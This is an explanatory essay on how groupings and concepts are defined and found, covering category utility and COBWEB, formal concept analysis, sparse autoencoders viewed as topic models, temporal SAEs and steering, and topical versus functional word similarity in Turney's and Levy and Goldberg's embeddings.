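If someone guesses each attribute of an item at random, choosing each value as often as it occurs, the probability of guessing a particular value and being right is the square of its frequency. The first sum in the brackets is the expected number of correct guesses when the guesser knows which group the item belongs to, and the second is the expected number without that knowledge. Dividing by $n$ makes groupings with different numbers of groups comparable.

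For the four passages, the attributes are setting and act. Without the groups, the guesser gets each attribute right half the time, for an expected total of 1 correct guess. Grouping by setting lets the guesser always get the setting right but still get the act right only half the time, which raises the total to 1.5. This grouping therefore scores $(1.5 - 1)/2 = 0.25$, and so does grouping by act. The diagonal grouping, which pairs passages that share neither attribute, scores 0. Putting each passage in its own group also scores $(2 - 1)/4 = 0.25$, so grouping by setting or by act is no better than not grouping at all. This seems right, because so far knowing the act doesn't help the guesser predict anything else.

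Suppose a third attribute records what happens next, and a journey follows each farewell while an apology follows each quarrel. The total without groups is now 1.5. Knowing the act makes two guesses certain, so the grouping by act scores $(2.5 - 1.5)/2 = 0.5$. The grouping by setting stays at $(2 - 1.5)/2 = 0.25$.

| Grouping | Setting and act | Setting, act and what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| By setting | 0.25 | 0.25 |
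| By act | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Diagonals | 0 | 0 |
| Four separate passages | 0.25 | 0.375 |

In ordinary text, however, grouping by setting usually scores higher than grouping by act. Passages set on a ship tend to mention a deck, a captain, a chart and bad weather, whereas people can say goodbye with a kiss, a handshake or hardly any words. If $s$ two-valued attributes go perfectly with the setting and $t$ with the act, the two groupings score $s/4$ and $t/4$. If each attribute is whether a particular word occurs, with 20 words tied to the setting and 4 to the act, the scores are 5 and 1.

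K-means behaved in much the same way, and in fact the two criteria are mathematically equivalent once the number of groups is fixed. To see this, write each attribute value as a column that contains 1 for items that have the value and 0 for the rest. A column with mean $p$ has variance $p - p^2$. If its mean within group $C_k$ is $p_k$, then grouping reduces the average squared error by

$$(p - p^2) - \sum_k P(C_k)(p_k - p_k^2) = \sum_k P(C_k)\,p_k^2 - p^2$$

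which is exactly what this value contributes to the bracket in category utility. So asking for predictions doesn't by itself favour a different kind of group from asking for similarity. It matters which attributes one wants to predict, and a researcher who cares about plot has a reason to include what happens next.

Fisher (1987), in *Improving Inference Through Conceptual Clustering*, tested COBWEB on 47 cases of soybean disease with 35 attributes each, plus the diagnosis. The program takes in one case at a time and builds a tree of groups, without a preset number of groups. At each level it can add the case to an existing group, start a new one, merge two groups or split one, and it chooses the option with the highest category utility.

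After five cases, COBWEB correctly diagnosed 88% of the other 42, and after ten it made no mistakes. When Fisher removed the diagnosis from the data, the four diseases still appeared as groups in the tree. Averaged over all 36 attributes, COBWEB predicted about 88% of missing values correctly, compared with 72% for always choosing the most common value. The advantage was greater for attributes that depended strongly on others.

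The groups predicted things about cases that COBWEB hadn't seen, which is much better evidence for a concept than a readable label. But Fisher attributes the perfect diagnoses to how regular the data are, and somebody had already chosen attributes relevant to plant disease, such as rainfall and the condition of the roots. For anyone interested in acts in novels, word counts would be a poor substitute for such a list.

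### Keeping both groupings

Formal concept analysis, which pairs a set of items with exactly the attributes they share, doesn't force a choice between setting and act. The items are the concept's extent and the attributes its intent. The four passages, with one attribute added, give this table:

| | Ship | Country house | Farewell | Quarrel | Someone leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship farewell | × | | × | | × |
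| Ship quarrel | × | | | × | |
| House farewell | | × | × | | × |
| House quarrel | | × | | × | × |

The concept whose extent is the two farewells has the intent "farewell, someone leaves". The concept whose extent is the two ship passages has the intent "ship". The ship farewell and the house quarrel share "someone leaves", because the maid leaves the room during the quarrel. The house farewell also has that attribute, so the smallest concept that contains the ship farewell and the house quarrel has all three passages in its extent.

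The table has 11 formal concepts. One concept lies below another if its extent is a subset of the other's, which also means that its intent includes all of the other's attributes. For example, "farewell" lies below "someone leaves". This ordering forms a lattice, in which any two concepts have a largest concept below both and a smallest concept above both. The largest concept below "ship" and "farewell" contains only the ship farewell. The smallest concept above "farewell" and "country house" is "someone leaves". Unlike a tree, a lattice can contain groups that partly overlap, so it can include both the ship passages and the farewells.

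The lattice also supports inferences. In this table, if a passage is a farewell, then someone leaves, and that will probably hold for a fifth passage. The table also shows that if a passage takes place in a country house, then someone leaves, but that is an accident of the sample. The lattice does not distinguish the two inferences. If we keep adding attributes until every set of passages has an attribute of its own, all 16 sets become formal concepts, and Watanabe's problem returns.

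### Detection, separation and approximation

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to get attributes without asking an expert, since "feature 312 is active" can be an attribute like any other. Zhang and colleagues connect the two ideas in this way. They treat a human concept as a set of points in the space of a network's activity vectors. In the simplest SAEs, each feature is active on everything to one side of a flat boundary, and several features together pick out the region where all of them are active. A network has learned a concept to the extent that some such region matches the set, and Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels of matching:

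| Level | What the features have to do | When it is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Be active on all examples of the concept | Almost always |
| Separation | Also exclude every other observed example | With one feature, if the convex hull of the concept doesn't meet the convex hull of everything else; with several, if the concept's convex hull contains no other examples |
| Approximation | Also match the concept where there are no observations | To any accuracy, only if the concept is convex, apart from negligible exceptions |

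The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex region that contains it. Detection is a weak criterion, since a feature that is active on every input detects every concept.

In the rectangle of four passages, the convex hull of the farewells is the top side and that of the quarrels is the bottom side. These don't meet, so one feature can separate farewells from quarrels, and one feature can separate the two settings in the same way. The hulls of the diagonal pairs cross in the middle, so no single feature can separate those pairs, but two features can by marking out a strip along one diagonal. If the vectors also differ along a third dimension, so that the four points no longer lie in a plane, one feature can separate any pair from the other. Real activity vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so being able to separate a small group of examples is weak evidence that the group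 is a concept.

Approximating a concept is harder than separating it from another. A feature that separates farewells from quarrels is active on every vector above a line, including vectors far from any passage that anyone has written. To approximate the concept, the features have to surround it. For a convex concept with a smooth boundary and effective dimension $r$, the best guaranteed bound on the error with $m$ features shrinks in proportion to $m^{-2/(r-1)}$. Doubling the number of features halves this bound when $r = 3$, but lowers it by only 1.4% when $r = 101$.

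Zhang and colleagues tested this on clusters of points in two dimensions, where they knew the concepts in advance. They scored matches by F1, which is high only if the features cover most of the concept and little else. For a concept that no single feature could separate, a standard SAE scored 0.41 with its best feature and 0.85 with four features. Another concept overlapped with three others and was harder to approximate; its score rose from 0.28 to 0.63. These are the best results from ten random seeds, so a typical run may score lower.

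They also tested the match in reverse, by taking the features that best fitted a concept and finding which concept best fitted those features. For clusters that didn't overlap, the standard SAEs led back to a different concept 44% of the time when they had twice as many features as input dimensions, and 1% of the time when they had 64 times as many. For overlapping clusters, the figures were 69% and 22%. Settings and acts overlap, so someone who labels features in a library of novels should probably expect results more like those for overlapping clusters.

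### Feature splitting and absorption

A larger SAE often has several narrow features where a smaller one had a single broad feature. In terms of sets, feature splitting means that the broad region $\theta$ is roughly a union of narrow ones that hardly overlap:

$$\theta \approx \theta_1 \cup \dots \cup \theta_r, \qquad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \varnothing \ \text{ for } j \neq l$$

The overlaps are small because an input in several regions would activate several features, which the sparsity penalty discourages. A "farewell" feature might split into "farewell at a harbour" and "farewell at a house". Both are readable, but what they share no longer has its own feature. Requiring both features to be active doesn't recover the shared pattern, because hardly any passage activates both. In the lattice, if no single feature is active on every passage in both groups, the smallest concept above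 them contains every passage.

Feature absorption affects concepts that contain narrower ones. Ideally, a farewell by telegram activates both the farewell feature and the telegram-farewell feature. With absorption, the farewell feature is inactive on some telegram farewells.

A small calculation shows why training encourages this. Let $p$ be the direction for farewells and $q$ the direction for what is specific to telegram farewells, both of length 1 and at right angles. A telegram farewell then has the activity vector $p + q$. An SAE with one feature for $p$ and another for $q$ needs two entries of 1, which gives a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the second feature points along $p + q$ instead, a single entry of $\sqrt{2}$ gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. A separate feature for $q$ is unnecessary because $q$ never occurs without $p$. But the farewell feature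 is now inactive on telegram farewells, and someone who labelled it after reading its most active examples wouldn't notice.

Zhang and colleagues suggest listing which features should be active on each narrow concept and flagging any that aren't. This seems useful for auditing a sparse autoencoder, but it requires knowing the concept hierarchy first.

### Whether sets of examples can capture meaning

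A common objection to treating concepts as sets is that different concepts can have the same members. The stock example in philosophy is that every animal with a heart has kidneys, and vice versa, yet having a heart isn't the same as having kidneys. Similarly, if every farewell in a library comes before a separation, and no other passage does, then "farewell" and "passage before a separation" pick out the same passages. Formal concept analysis has this problem too, even though its concepts include intents (sets of shared attributes), because it puts both attributes into one concept.

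The objection seems correct for sets of observed examples. It has less force against approximation, which also covers unobserved cases, since there could be an animal with a heart and no kidneys. Some properties can't occur without each other even in unobserved cases, such as Blumson's example of being triangular and being trilateral. But Zhang and colleagues use sets of activity vectors, and they rely on a finding that language models turn different texts into different vectors, so sentences about triangular figures and sentences about trilateral ones can form different sets. If anything, such sets are too sensitive to wording, since a farewell in French belongs with the English ones only because somebody who understands both languages puts it there.

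A more serious problem is that approximation requires knowing whether each unseen case is a member, and the examples don't determine this. The experiments treated all the unseen points, which filled the gaps between the known clusters, as non-members. That penalises features that extend too far, but it would equally penalise a feature for extending to a new kind of farewell. For example, in a library of books written before the telegraph, a goodbye by telegram might well fall into one of the gaps.

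Sets also have trouble with some combinations. A ship farewell belongs to both the ship passages and the farewells, so two features that are active together can represent it. But a toy ship isn't a ship, so it isn't in the intersection of toys and ships and has to be represented some other way.

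## What a topic is, and whether sparse autoencoders find topics

Most people would say a passage set on a ship is about the sea. Fewer would say it is about farewell, even if someone in it says goodbye. This everyday sense of "about" is loose, whereas topic models define a topic exactly. The definition matters for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because Girrbach and Akata argue that an SAE is a topic model. If they are right, much of what interpretability researchers call concepts would be topics.

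### Latent Dirichlet allocation

The classic topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) introduced in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*. LDA is a made-up recipe for writing documents. Fitting it to a collection means looking for topics that would make the real documents probable if someone had followed the recipe. A topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary, so a sea topic would give "captain" and "deck" fairly high probabilities and "carriage" a very low one. The recipe for a document is:

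1. Choose the number of words, $N$.
2. Choose the topic proportions $\theta$, such as 70% sea and 30% family. They come from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of shares that add up to 1.
3. For each of the $N$ words, pick a topic at random according to $\theta$, then pick a word at random from that topic.

If $\beta_{k,w}$ is the probability of word $w$ in topic $k$, then each word in the document is $w$ with probability

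$$p(w \mid \theta) = \sum_k \theta_k\, \beta_{k,w}$$

Suppose "captain" has probability 0.02 in the sea topic and 0.001 in the family topic. With the proportions above, each word is "captain" with probability 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0143.

The probability of the whole document, given $\theta$, is the product of these probabilities. A product doesn't depend on the order of its factors, so LDA treats a document as a bag of words. "The mate threatened the captain" and "the captain threatened the mate" are the same document to LDA. As Blei and colleagues point out, such models also ignore the order of the documents. If each document is a passage from a novel, we could shuffle the passages without changing their probability under the model. LDA therefore can't use the fact that a journey tends to follow a farewell, which is the sort of regularity that gave grouping by act its advantage under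 category utility.

LDA can also learn topics for acts. If farewells share enough vocabulary, such as "goodbye" and "kissed", they can get a topic, and LDA can then represent a ship farewell as a mixture of the sea topic and the farewell topic. But acts usually have fewer characteristic words than settings do.

Blei and colleagues fitted 100 topics to 16,000 newswire articles. They found that a new article, about the William Randolph Hearst Foundation giving money to New York arts organisations, drew on four topics, which they named "Arts", "Budgets", "Children" and "Education". The model split the words of the foundation's name among several topics, because a bag of words doesn't record that they form a name. The top words of "Education" include "school" and "teachers", but also "Haiti" and the names of two Haitian leaders. So a topic in the technical sense needn't be a subject that anyone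 would recognise. In a footnote, Blei and colleagues write that they chose the word "topics" for its intuitive appeal and "make no epistemological claims" about topics beyond their usefulness for describing word probabilities.

### Topics from clusters

Other methods get topics by clustering. Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, describe a popular one called BERTopic. It starts from an embedding of each document, reduces the number of dimensions and looks for dense groups. It then treats each cluster as one long document and scores word $i$ in cluster $k$ by

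$$\text{tf}_{k,i} \cdot \log\left(1 + \frac{A}{\text{tf}_i}\right)$$

where $\text{tf}_{k,i}$ is how often the word occurs in the cluster, $\text{tf}_i$ how often it occurs in all clusters, and $A$ the average number of words per cluster. Suppose $A$ is 1,000 and both "captain" and "said" occur 50 times in a cluster. If "captain" occurs 60 times overall and "said" 5,000 times, their scores are about 144 and 9.

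BERTopic's word list describes a group that has already been formed, whereas in LDA the distribution over words is the topic. BERTopic may be sensitive to word order, because its embedding network reads the words in order. But it gives each document at most one topic, so a ship farewell can't be grouped with both the ship passages and the farewells, as in k-means. In Blei and colleagues' tests on two collections, LDA predicted unseen documents better than a simpler word-count model that allowed only one topic per document.

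### From a topic model to the SAE loss

Girrbach and Akata start their argument from a "continuous topic model", which follows the same steps as LDA but produces an embedding instead of a list of words.

| | LDA | Continuous topic model |
|---|---|---|
| A topic is | A distribution over words | A direction $\mu_k$, with some spread around it |
| Topic proportions | $\theta$, from a Dirichlet distribution | The same |
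| Number of draws | $N$ words | $N$ contributions |
| Each draw | Pick a topic, then a word from it | Pick a topic, then a vector near its direction, and multiply it by a random strength |
| The document is | The word counts | The sum of the contributions, plus noise |

To get from here to an SAE, Girrbach and Akata assume that:

- each embedding is the sum of a very large number of very small contributions, whose total stays finite;
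- all contributions from a topic point in exactly the same direction;
- given the proportions, the total strengths of different topics are independent of one another.

The total strength of topic $k$ then follows a Gamma distribution, a common distribution for positive quantities, with shape $\kappa\theta_k$ and rate $\beta$ (here a single number, unrelated to LDA's word probabilities). When $\kappa$ is large, each topic's share of the total is close to $\theta_k$. The embedding is therefore approximately $D = sW\theta + \text{noise}$, where $s$ is the total strength and the columns of $W$ are the topic directions. Write $a = s\theta$ for the list of topic strengths. The most probable $s$ and $\theta$ for a given embedding are the ones that minimise

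$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|D - Wa\|_2^2 + \beta s + (1-\kappa)\log s + \sum_k (1-\alpha_k)\log\theta_k$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and the $\alpha_k$ are the settings of the Dirichlet distribution. Setting $\kappa$ and every $\alpha_k$ to 1 removes both logarithms. The entries of $a$ are never negative and add up to $s$, so what remains is

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|D - Wa\|_2^2 + \beta\|a\|_1$$

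This is the SAE loss up to a constant factor. The dictionary directions correspond to topics, and the activations to how much of each topic a document contains. Girrbach and Akata give a similar derivation for Top-k SAEs, with the number of active topics fixed.

The last step is hard to reconcile with an earlier one, which needed $\kappa$ to be large. For two topics with proportions of one half each, the actual shares have a standard deviation of about 0.05 when $\kappa = 100$ and about 0.35 when $\kappa = 1$. At $\kappa = 1$, the shares in an embedding are therefore a poor estimate of the document's underlying proportions.

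Setting every $\alpha_k$ to 1 also makes all topic mixtures equally probable in advance, which is an odd assumption about documents. Girrbach and Akata's text experiments use 3,072 features. With that many topics, the largest topic in a document drawn from this model would make up only 0.28% of it on average. Fitted SAEs have mostly zero entries because training optimises for the single best $a$, which looks quite different from a typical draw from the model. Values of $\alpha_k$ below 1 would favour documents with a few main topics but would also bring back one of the logarithms.

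The same loss also follows from a model without any topics. Suppose each entry of $a$ independently follows an exponential distribution with rate $\beta$. Then

$$-\log p(a) = \beta\sum_k a_k + \text{constant} = \beta\|a\|_1 + \text{constant}$$

and adding the reconstruction error gives the SAE loss again. The entries could be themes, but they could equally be the hidden causes that Squires and Ravikumar have in mind, or properties such as "is a question" and "is in French". So the derivation shows that one can interpret an SAE as a topic model, at least approximately. Whether its features are in fact themes depends on the data and the embeddings.

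### Testing SAEs as topic models

To compare SAEs with other topic models, Girrbach and Akata had to reduce thousands of features to between 50 and 500 topics, each a list of words. They trained an SAE on document embeddings and fitted a distribution over words to each feature, based on the documents in which it was active. They then used k-means to merge features with similar words.

The five text datasets were newsgroup posts, film reviews, restaurant reviews, news stories and tweets. The three image datasets covered everyday objects, food and scenes, and the words for the images came from captions generated by another model. The baselines were eight neural topic models. Girrbach and Akata did not include the original LDA, and they left out BERTopic because it assigns each document at most one topic.

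They measured coherence with an intruder test and a rating. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) introduced the intruder test, in which a judge sees a few words from one topic and one word from another, and has to find the odd one out. Here the judge was a language model, Phi-4, which was given five of a topic's top 20 words plus the intruder, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Phi-4 also rated the top 20 words from 0 (unrelated) to 100 (as closely related as a list of citrus fruits).

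A method could score well on both by finding one good topic and repeating it. The diversity score guards against this by measuring how far, on average, the top words of one topic would have to move in a word-embedding space to match those of another.

| With 50 topics | SAE topics | Best baseline on that measure |
|---|---|---|
| Text: intruder accuracy | 54.3% | 44.6% |
| Text: coherence rating | 77.3 | 70.2 |
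| Text: diversity | 3.67 | 3.87 |
| Images: intruder accuracy | 42.6% | 42.3% |
| Images: coherence rating | 85.1 | 80.4 |
| Images: diversity | 3.70 | 3.94 |

The SAE topics were the most coherent on average, though on images their lead in the intruder test was negligible. They were less diverse than the best baseline on text and three baselines on images. A simpler measure of diversity is the proportion of distinct words among all the top words. On text, the SAE topics came fourth by this measure, with 73% against 94% for the best method. But as the number of topics rose from 50 to 500, that method's coherence rating fell from 70 to 18, while the SAE topics' rating fell only from 77 to 71.

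The averages on text also combine datasets with different results. CombinedTM, a baseline that uses embeddings too, did no better than guessing on tweets. Without the tweets, its average intruder accuracy at 50 topics rises from 40.9% to 46.9%, compared with 54.0% for the SAE topics. On newsgroup posts, it beat the SAE topics whenever there were 200 or more topics.

It is less clear how much of the coherence comes from the SAE. The pipeline merges features whose words have similar embeddings, and the judge checks whether the words in each merged topic go together. The baselines don't include the same pipeline with random directions in place of the learned ones, which would help separate the SAE's contribution from that of the merging step.

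Coherence scores in general also warrant caution. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) found that automated scores based on word co-occurrence ranked some models above others when human ratings and intruder tests did not. A language-model judge may well be better than those scores, and Girrbach and Akata cite evidence that such judges agree with people. Fit to the data can't replace coherence as a measure, because Chang and colleagues found that models that predict unseen documents better may have less meaningful topics.

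A coherent list of words can still be a poor description of the documents. Girrbach and Akata therefore gave Phi-4 each document with one active and one inactive topic, and asked whether each topic was relevant. Accuracy was 66.5% for the SAE topics and 61.7% for the best baseline, while guessing would give 50%. But Phi-4 classified only 38% of the active SAE topics as relevant, compared with 29% for the best baseline.

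None of these measures could show that a feature represents an act, because they all depend on lists of words. A feature that picked out farewells perfectly might still get a vague list, since few words are specific to farewells, and that would count against the method.

### Features at single tokens

Girrbach and Akata's SAEs take one vector for a whole document or image. Interpretability researchers more often train SAEs on the vectors that a language model computes at each token (a word or piece of a word). These vectors have to contain whatever information helps predict the next token, including a lot about grammar.

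Zheng and colleagues built topic models from such token-level features. They counted how many tokens in a document strongly activated each feature, used a language model to filter out features that were unclear or merely grammatical, and ran LDA on the counts. Features take the place of words in this model, so a topic is a distribution over features. Girrbach and Akata instead treat each feature as a topic. If token-level features were already topics, the filtering and LDA would presumably be unnecessary.

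The method did best on abstract material. On a collection of poems, its intruder accuracy was 73%, compared with 55% for LDA on words, and nearly all its topics differed from those LDA found. On Wikipedia articles and summaries of congressional bills, over 70% of its topics roughly matched an LDA topic.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, try to separate topic-like features from grammatical ones during training. They complain that ordinary SAEs often find features such as "the phrase 'The' at the start of sentences". Their explanation is that the training treats tokens as unrelated, although the subject of a text changes slowly and its grammar changes from word to word. (They draw partly on a 2004 model that combined topics with syntax.)

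A temporal SAE reserves 20% of its features for slowly changing information. These features have to reconstruct the activity vector as well as they can by themselves, and the other 80% help with what is left over. An extra contrastive term applies only to the slow features. For token $t$ of text $i$ in a training batch, its main part is

$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)})\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)})\big)}$$

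where $z_t^{(i)}$ is the list of slow-feature activations. The term is small if the activations resemble those at the previous token and differ from those in other texts. Without the comparison to other texts, the slow features could satisfy it by never changing at all.

Bhalla and colleagues tested this on two small language models, using exam questions from many subjects. Simple classifiers predicted a question's subject, and which question a token came from, much better using temporal SAEs than ordinary ones, with little or no loss for parts of speech. The slow features carried most of the information about subject, and the others mainly encoded grammar. The temporal SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones. On the larger model, automated scores for how well a label explains a feature were 0.83 for the temporal SAE and both ordinary designs, so an SAE can have equally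 readable features whether or not it separates subject from grammar.

The results depended on which tokens the training compared. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier one, up to about 25 tokens back, instead of the one just before it, accuracy at identifying the question rose by 11 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 10 points on parts of speech and by only 2 on subject. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), other researchers used the method to study reasoning that a model spreads over many tokens.

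A text's subject changes more slowly than its grammar, which helps tell the two apart, but an author's style and the language of a book change even more slowly, and they aren't topics. In each of the four passages, the setting and the act both last throughout, so comparing neighbouring tokens gives no reason to prefer either as the topic. Comparing tokens from different chapters would probably favour the ship, since a voyage tends to last longer than a farewell.

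### Whether themes can also steer a model

Girrbach and Akata conclude that SAE features are "thematic components rather than steerable directions", but this doesn't follow from the derivation. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to a model's activity while it generates text, in order to change what it writes. The SAE loss only measures how well the features reconstruct activity the model has already produced. It doesn't determine what happens when someone changes that activity.

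A theme can also be a steerable direction. Zheng and colleagues turned each topic into a steering direction by adding up its features' directions, weighted by importance. A language model then picked the text that best fitted the topic from equal numbers of steered and unsteered texts. It picked a steered text between 84% and 99% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with the 50% expected if steering had no effect. The test is lenient, because each topic got several attempts at different strengths, and the three highest strengths produced 80% of the wins. The text also became much less natural at the highest strength, but the topics clearly influenced what the steered model wrote.

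Girrbach and Akata's weaker claim, that single features may be poorly suited to control, has more support. Zheng and colleagues' steering worked best when it used all of a topic's features rather than only the top one, five or ten. But Bhalla and colleagues steered with 30 individual features and found that slow features, which are more theme-like, gave a better trade-off between expressing the feature and keeping the text coherent than features from ordinary SAEs did. Ordinary features often made the model repeat particular tokens.

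SAEs have done worse than simple prompting in steering benchmarks. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that prompting is hard to beat because developers train language models to follow instructions. They think SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts that nobody has specified in advance.

Some SAE features are hard to describe as themes. SAEs trained on news headlines had features for cats, climate change and the film industry, but also for direct requests and "how to" questions. On speeches in Congress, one feature responded to mentions of North Dakota and another to criticism of Congress for failing to act. A senator can criticise inaction on the postal service or the national debt, so the second feature isn't tied to one subject and is closer to "quarrel" than to "at sea".

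Girrbach and Akata concede that document embeddings also encode sentiment, length and style, and that an SAE may pick these up alongside themes. They add that this is true of every topic model that uses embeddings. When they compared large image collections, they sorted their merged topics into concrete ones, about visible objects, and abstract ones, about qualities such as mood, perspective and layout, and analysed only the concrete ones. That is reasonable for finding out what a collection depicts, but a person or another model still had to separate the topics from everything else the SAE had found.

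## Topical and functional similarity between words

It is easier to separate subject matter from everything else with single words, because a researcher can decide in advance which evidence about a word to count. "Carpenter" and "wood" have topical similarity because they belong to the same subject, carpentry. "Carpenter" and "mason" have functional similarity because they play the same role in different subjects, that of someone who shapes a material into something useful.

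### Turney's two spaces

Turney (2013), in *Domain and Function*, gave every word two vectors, one for topical similarity (which Turney calls "domain similarity") and one for functional similarity. Both sets of vectors came from the same 50 billion words of text from university websites, and each covered about 114,000 words and phrases. The two sets differed in what the program counted near each word.

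For domain space, the program looked up to seven words to either side of the target word and recorded the nearest noun on each side, ignoring grammar. In a sentence about taking a boat out on a lake, it would record "lake" as a context of "boat". For function space, it looked only three tokens to either side and recorded patterns that include a verb. The phrase "used from a boat" becomes "used from D X", where X is the target word and D stands for any word like "a" or "the". "X gives", "gives X" and "gives to X" are three separate contexts, which usually correspond to the giver, the gift and the recipient. Because all three occur near "gives", nearness alone can't distinguish these roles, though it can indicate a word's topic.

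Raw counts would give too much weight to nouns like "time", which turn up near almost everything. Turney replaced the count for word $i$ and context $j$ with

$$x_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ \log \frac{p_{ij}}{p_i\, p_j}\right)$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the share of all counts that belong to this word in this context, and $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the overall shares of the word and the context. If the two are unrelated, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. After compressing the vectors, Turney compared them by cosine, writing $D$ for similarity in domain space and $F$ for similarity in function space.

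An analogy such as "carpenter is to wood as mason is to stone" uses both. Carpenter and mason have similar functions, and so do wood and stone, while each pair stays within one subject. Turney scored the analogy "a is to b as c is to d" by

$$\sqrt{F(a,c)\,F(b,d)} \quad \text{if} \quad \sqrt{D(a,b)\,D(c,d)} \ \ge\ \sqrt{D(a,d)\,D(c,b)}$$

and gave it 0 otherwise. The condition is there to reject "carpenter is to stone as mason is to wood", which has the same functional similarities but mixes up the subjects.

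Turney tested the two-space model on 374 multiple-choice questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. It got 51.1% right, compared with 57.0% for the average applicant and 20% for guessing. Function space accounted for nearly all of the model's score, since dropping the condition on domains lowered it only to 50.8%. Turney suspected that the exam hardly tests domains, so he added a crossed version of each option, giving every question ten options. The full model then scored 47.9%, and function space alone scored 27.5%.

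That drop was almost inevitable, because function space gives the right answer and its crossed twin exactly the same score and can only choose between them at random. A single space that merged all the contexts from both spaces is a more informative comparison, and it scored 38.2%. It used the same evidence as the two-space model, so keeping the two kinds of similarity apart seems to help in itself.

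Turney also tried to recover a distinction psychologists had drawn by hand in 1990. Of their 144 word pairs, a third were similar only (table and bed), a third were associated only (cradle and baby) and a third were both (ale and beer). Turney ranked all the pairs by $F/D$ to find those that were similar only, by $D/F$ to find those that were associated only, and by $\sqrt{DF}$ to find those that were both. With the settings from the SAT test, the top ten pairs in these rankings included seven, nine and nine with the expected label, respectively, compared with about three by chance. With two other groups of settings, the top ten by $F/D$ included nine and five. A classifier that used all three scores classified at most 61% of the pairs correctly, so the two spaces match the psychologists' distinction only roughly.

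### The carpenter and the mason

A corpus of two sentences, "carpenter cut wood" and "mason cut stone", is enough to show how the choice of context determines the kind of similarity. Each word gets a vector with a 1 for every context it occurs in and a 0 for every other context.

| What counts as a context | Contexts of "carpenter" | Contexts of "wood" | Contexts of "mason" | Cosine of carpenter and wood | Cosine of carpenter and mason |
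|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole document (here, a sentence) | Document 1 | Document 1 | Document 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The other words in the sentence | cut, wood | carpenter, cut | cut, stone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The grammatical relation to the verb | subject of "cut" | object of "cut" | subject of "cut" | 0 | 1 |

In the middle row, each word has two contexts, and all the words share one of them, "cut". The cosine is therefore $1/(\sqrt{2}\sqrt{2}) = 0.5$ for both pairs. The sentences and the formula are the same in all three rows, but the nearest neighbour of "carpenter" changes from "wood" to "mason".

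We can also mix the first and third kinds of context, giving documents a weight of $a$ and grammatical relations a weight of $b$:

$$\cos(\text{carpenter}, \text{wood}) = \frac{a^2}{a^2+b^2} \qquad \cos(\text{carpenter}, \text{mason}) = \frac{b^2}{a^2+b^2}$$

This is the same trade-off as between setting and act in the four passages, where the one with the larger weight determined the grouping. The two cosines always add up to 1, so in this merged space one kind of similarity can increase only if the other decreases. This may partly explain why Turney's merged space did worse than two separate ones.

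The example favors grammatical relations, though. If we add the sentence "saw cut wood", then "saw" is also a subject of "cut", and its cosine with "carpenter" is 1, although a saw is a tool and not a craftsman. If the mason had chiselled the stone instead of cutting it, the cosine of "carpenter" and "mason" would be 0. A large corpus should correct most such accidents, because "carpenter" and "mason" both occur as objects of "hire", "pay" and "argue with", verbs that seldom take "saw" as an object.

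### Neighbours of Hogwarts, Turing and Florida

In *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) made the comparison on a realistic scale. They modified word2vec, the program that pulls the vectors of neighbouring words together, to accept any kind of context. They then trained three versions on English Wikipedia. Two used neighbouring words as context, one with up to five on each side and the other with up to two. The third used grammatical relations from an automatic parser.

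Their example sentence is "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope". A window of two words on each side of "discovers" includes "Australian", which has little to do with discovering, and misses "telescope". The parser connects "discovers" to "scientist" as its subject, to "star" as its object and to "telescope" through the preposition "with".

For some words, the resulting neighbours were strikingly different. These are three of the five nearest in each case:

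| Target word | Window of five words | Grammatical relations |
|---|---|---|
| Hogwarts | Dumbledore, Malfoy, Snape | Sunnydale, Collinwood, Greendale |
| Turing | nondeterministic, computability, finite-state | Pauling, Hotelling, Hamming |
| Florida | Gainesville, Jacksonville, Tampa | Texas, Louisiana, California |

With the five-word window, the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books, were characters from the same books. With grammatical relations, they were what Levy and Goldberg describe as famous schools. For "Florida", the five-word window gave cities in the state, grammatical relations gave other states, and the two-word window gave a mix of both, including Alabama, Texas, Gainesville and Tallahassee. The choice of context didn't always matter, since the neighbours of "Batman" were other comic-book characters in all three versions.

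To check that these weren't just well-chosen examples, Levy and Goldberg took word pairs that people had classified as similar or related, ranked them by cosine, and measured how well the ranking placed similar pairs above related ones. The grammatical embeddings separated the two kinds best, followed by the two-word window and then the five-word window. The psychologists' pairs that Turney had used showed the same general pattern. Wider windows therefore produced more topical embeddings, which makes sense because a large enough window covers the whole document.

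The advantage of grammatical relations has held up better than the effect of window width. In *A Deeper Look into Dependency-Based Word Embeddings*, MacAvaney and Zeldes (2018) tested ten kinds of grammatical context on a newer copy of Wikipedia. On the psychologists' pairs, the resulting embeddings scored between 0.71 and 0.79 at ranking similar pairs above related ones. Four embeddings based on neighbouring words scored between 0.46 and 0.54, where a random ranking would score about 0.5. Windows of two and five words scored almost the same, at 0.54 and 0.52. These two used a different variant of word2vec from Levy and Goldberg's, which may explain why window width made so little difference.

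Some of the ten versions recorded which words the parser had linked but not how. In the carpenter example, this would make "cut" the only context of every noun, so all the cosines would be 1. On real text, the unlabelled versions still scored 0.71 and 0.74. Most of the improvement over windows therefore seems to come from selecting the right neighbours, and less from recording which word is the subject and which is the object.

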